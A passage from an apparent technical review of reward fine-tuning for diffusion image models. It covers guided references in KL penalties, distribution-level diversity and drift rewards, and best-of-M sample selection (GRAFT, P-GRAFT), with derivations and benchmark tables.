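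At $\gamma=1$ the sampler uses only the prediction made with the prompt, which halves the number of network evaluations. The standard $\gamma$ for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is 4.5. Cao and colleagues found that switching guidance off, without changing the weights, lowered that model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.28 and its ImageReward from 0.92 to −0.50.

Many methods that train on re-noised samples switch guidance off to save computation, and so their penalty pulls the model towards these weaker images. If the model will later be used with guidance, the penalty also leaves part of its behaviour unconstrained. Let $\delta_c$ and $\delta_\varnothing$ be the changes that fine-tuning makes to the two predictions. The change in the velocity that a guided sampler uses is

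$$G_p^\gamma-G_q^\gamma=\gamma\,\delta_c+(1-\gamma)\,\delta_\varnothing.$$

At $\gamma=4.5$ this is $4.5\,\delta_c-3.5\,\delta_\varnothing$. An unguided penalty measures only $\delta_c$, so the prediction without the prompt can drift without penalty, and the guided sampler multiplies that drift by 3.5.

AGA penalises the whole guided difference instead. Cao and colleagues point out that its two parts can cancel. If $\delta_\varnothing$ is about 1.29 times $\delta_c$, the penalty at $\gamma=4.5$ is zero even though both predictions have changed. A user who then sets $\gamma$ to 1 or 7 gets a velocity that differs from the reference model's. The penalty constrains the model only at the guidance scale used in training, just as a bound on the path-wise KL applies only to the sampler used to measure it.

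For finished samples, the choice of reference has a simple interpretation. Write $q_0^\gamma$ for the reference's output at guidance scale $\gamma$. Then

$$\mathbb E_{p_0}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0^\gamma)=\mathbb E_{p_0}\Big[r+\beta\log\frac{q_0^\gamma}{q_0^1}\Big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0^1).$$

Using the guided reference is therefore like adding a bonus for images that guidance makes more common. An image that guidance makes 20 times as common gets a bonus of about $3\beta$.

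This identity concerns the endpoint KL, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their velocity penalty equals that KL. Guidance makes the equality less likely because it reshapes the density of noised images at each noise level, which generally gives a different distribution from reshaping the clean images and then adding noise. Even with perfect predictions, a guided sampler may not reverse any noising process.

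### Tests with a guided reference

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, keep the faster unguided sampler but use the guided reference in the penalty, which becomes $\|v_p^c-G_q^\gamma\|^2$. Without a reward, this penalty would train the model to produce images that look guided, using one network evaluation per step. Each image's penalty weight is proportional to its raw reward, so low-reward images can change quickly while high-reward images stay close to the reference.

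For the reward part, their method (CRD) estimates the log ratio between the current model and a slowly updated copy from the difference in their denoising losses. It then subtracts the group average from both this estimate and the reward, and fits the centred estimate to the centred reward. Subtracting the average cancels the unknown normaliser, which is the same for every image from a prompt. With equal weights in the average, the loss is the variance of the mismatch within each group, similar to the variance objective of Ou and colleagues.

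On composition, CRD reached a GenEval score of 0.93 with an ImageReward of 0.98, while DiffusionNFT reached 0.92 with an ImageReward of 0.63. On text rendering, CRD reached an accuracy of 0.92 with an ImageReward of 0.87, close to the original model's ImageReward. DiffusionNFT reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81.

In the same table, however, AWM, which also trains on re-noised samples but uses an ordinary loss, reached 0.97 on text with an ImageReward of −0.64 without guidance. With guidance it reached 0.96 on text with an ImageReward of 0.96, better than CRD on both measures, although Zhu and colleagues say its images look over-saturated. Much of the protection may therefore come from guidance, whatever the form of the penalty. CRD also did not fully absorb guidance into the model, since adding guidance at a scale of 1.5 during sampling raised ImageReward on the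 composition task to 1.05 without lowering GenEval.

Cao and colleagues compared AGA with and without guidance. The last two columns give scores on general prompts.

| Task and run | Task score | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, no guidance | 0.94 | 0.54 | 5.15 |
| Composition, guidance 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5.32 |
| Text, no guidance | 0.94 | 0.83 | 5.31 |
| Text, guidance 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 5.24 |
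| PickScore, no guidance | 23.52 | 1.29 | 6.30 |
| PickScore, guidance 4.5 | 23.57 | 1.38 | 6.16 |

Guidance clearly improved general quality only on composition, where the model trained without guidance was also evaluated without it, which by itself lowers ImageReward. On text rendering, both models generated their test images at a guidance scale of 4.5, and guided training gave better accuracy but slightly worse general scores.

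The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reference, because guidance changed in both the training samples and the penalty at once. The penalty also had a very small weight, $10^{-4}$ on the mean squared velocity difference, compared with $5t^2$ on the reward term (1.25 at $t=0.5$). The guided training samples may well have mattered more than the guided reference.

Another test supports a guided reference less than it first appears to, because its baseline was unusually weak. A guided model trained only on text accuracy had an ImageReward of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for an unguided model trained on a mixture of text accuracy and PickScore. But the unguided model trained on text accuracy alone had reached 0.83.

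More guidance does not always help either. Cao and colleagues tried guidance scales of 1, 2, 4.5 and 6 on text rendering. The original model's HPSv3 preference score was highest at 6, but training at that scale over-saturated the images, and scores fell sharply after 150 steps. Training at 4.5 remained stable.

### Rewards for the output distribution

Even with a better reference, a velocity penalty constrains the output only indirectly. Passaro and colleagues say that the heuristic time weights on re-noised states further weaken the connection between the penalty and the output. They keep the velocity penalty for stability and add a term that depends on the finished images as a group.

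Let $\mathcal R(p_0)$ measure how far the model's output has moved from the reference's, or how little variety it has. The new objective is

$$\mathbb E_{p_0}[r]-\lambda\,\mathcal R(p_0)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,q_0).$$

Such a term has no obvious value for a single image, since one image has no diversity. Passaro and colleagues assign each image a value using the first variation, which is the derivative of $\mathcal R$ as the model produces that image slightly more often. They use its negative as an extra reward.

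DreamSim diversity gives the shortest derivation. Let $z(x)$ be an image's DreamSim feature vector, scaled to length 1, and let $\bar z$ be the average over the model's output. The average cosine distance between two samples is $1-\|\bar z\|^2$, so we can take $\mathcal R=\tfrac12\|\bar z\|^2$. If the distribution changes by a small amount $\varepsilon h$, where $h$ adds up to zero, then

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\frac12\Big\|\bar z+\varepsilon\!\int z(x)\,h(x)\,dx\Big\|^2\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\int \big(z(x)\cdot\bar z\big)\,h(x)\,dx.$$

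The derivative for image $x$ is $z(x)\cdot\bar z$, and the extra reward is $-z(x)\cdot\bar z$. Images that look like the average output lose reward.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also compares the output with the reference. In the version used here, the extra reward is

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_0}\|x-x'\|^b-\mathbb E_{y\sim q_0}\|x-y\|^b, \qquad 0<b<2.$$

It favours images far from the model's other samples and close to the reference's. Suppose cats sit at position 0 and dogs at position 1, the reference produces them equally often, and the model produces 90% cats. With $b=1$, a cat gets $0.1-0.5=-0.4$ and a dog gets $0.9-0.5=0.4$. When the model matches the reference, both get zero.

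If the model in this example stopped producing dogs altogether, every sample would get the same extra reward, and subtracting the group average would cancel it. The extra reward can therefore counteract a collapse in progress, but it cannot bring back something the model no longer generates.

The third choice, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of image features. For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2+(\sigma_p-\sigma_q)^2$. Its reward pushes the model's mean back towards the reference's, and favours unusual images when the model's spread is smaller than the reference's.

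With any of these terms, the optimum is the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp\big((r+\lambda r_{\mathcal R})/\beta\big)$ and renormalised, where $r_{\mathcal R}$ is the extra reward. This formula defines the optimum only implicitly, because $r_{\mathcal R}$ depends on the optimum itself. Training estimates $r_{\mathcal R}$ from the current group of images and adds it to each advantage. No gradient passes through the feature network. The extra computation makes each training step 3–9% longer.

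### What the added rewards gained

Passaro and colleagues added each reward to RAM and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on composition and text rendering, with three random seeds per setting. They compared the first checkpoints that reached a given task score, so a model could not look better by learning less. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between the trained and original models' images, using features from the Inception vision network and 64 images per prompt. They measured diversity with DreamSim features from an encoder that none of the rewards used. The RAM row is for the penalty weight with the least drift among those that reached the target on all three seeds.

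| Run | Composition at 0.96: drift | Composition: diversity | Text at 0.96: drift | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| RAM + MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| RAM + Fréchet | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| RAM + DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The paper's headline figures, up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift, come from different runs. The DreamSim reward increased diversity by 29% on composition, where it reduced drift by about 5%. The Fréchet reward reduced drift by 12% on text, compared with a RAM run that used a slightly different penalty weight. That reward targets the same kind of distance as the drift measure, so the 9% reduction with MMD is more independent evidence. Even the most diverse composition model lost about a quarter of the original model's diversity,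 compared with 42% for RAM alone.

Passaro and colleagues tuned the RAM baseline by trying whole-number penalty weights from 1 to 4 on composition and from 2 to 6 on text. On composition, only a weight of 2 reached 0.96 on every seed, so the DreamSim reward's 29% advantage is over a single setting. At a score of 0.95, which a weight of 3 also reached on every seed, the advantage was 18%. On text, weights of 4 and 5 reached the target but 3 did not, which suggests that chance partly determined which weights succeeded. The other baselines, including Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, were single checkpoints, so they give little evidence of what a search over their penalty weights would achieve.

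All the runs with added rewards kept a velocity penalty, at a weight of 2 on composition and 4 or 5 on text. The experiment therefore shows that distribution-level rewards usefully supplement this penalty, but does not test whether they can replace it. It also does not compare them with a correctly weighted path-wise KL, since RAM's penalty uses re-noised states and gives more weight to high noise levels. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that developers must tune $\lambda$ together with $\beta$, and that staying close to the pretrained distribution also preserves its biases.

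### Controlling the endpoint by selecting samples

GRAFT, the method in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), trains only on samples from the reference model that are accepted according to their rewards. This regularises the endpoint KL without computing it or adding a penalty. If an image $x$ is accepted with probability $a(x)$, the accepted images have density proportional to $q_0(x)\,a(x)$, which is the reward-weighted distribution for the reshaped reward $\beta\log a(x)$.

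Suppose the method keeps the best of $M$ images. An image that beats a fraction $F$ of the reference's output is accepted with probability $F^{M-1}$, so its reshaped reward is $\beta(M-1)\log F$. (The paper's text gives $M\log F$ for this case, but its general formula gives a factor of $M-1$.) With four candidates, an image at the 90th percentile is about 5.8 times as likely to be accepted as one at the median. These probabilities depend only on how the images rank, so multiplying every reward by ten does not change them.

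The selection rule also fixes the endpoint KL in advance. If rewards are continuous, the density of the accepted images relative to the reference is $MF^{M-1}$, and averaging its logarithm gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{accepted}\,\|\,q_0)=\log M-\frac{M-1}{M}.$$

Keeping the best of four images gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the sampler's output distribution, for any reward and any sampler. Keeping the best $K$ of $M$ gives at most $\log(M/K)$, or 2.3 nats for the best tenth. A developer can therefore control the divergence without computing any image's density.

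The formula describes the accepted images, and a network trained on them reproduces their distribution only approximately. The formula also assumes that all candidates come from the original reference, as they do in GRAFT. If a developer repeated the best-of-four selection five times, each time starting from the newly trained model, the result with perfect training would be equivalent to keeping the best of 1,024 images from the original reference. The endpoint KL would then be 5.9 nats, almost twice the sum of the KLs from the five rounds.

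The paper also proposes P-GRAFT, which trains the model only on the noisy part of the path. It scores finished images but trains on the partly denoised states that led to the accepted ones. The fine-tuned model learns to generate those states, and the reference model completes the image. Because the reference model does the remaining steps with or without fine-tuning, the KL divergence between the final image distributions cannot exceed the divergence at the handover.

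At a noisier handover point, the states have a simpler distribution, which is easier for a network to learn, but they reveal less about the final reward. In the paper's experiments on generated molecules, the remaining uncertainty about stability, measured as variance, was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through, and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. Selecting states halfway through would therefore use almost no information about which molecules turn out stable.

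P-GRAFT raised Stable Diffusion v2's VQAScore, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, by 8.81%. It also outperformed policy-gradient methods on that measure. VQAScore is computed separately for each image, so it does not measure how much variety the model retained.
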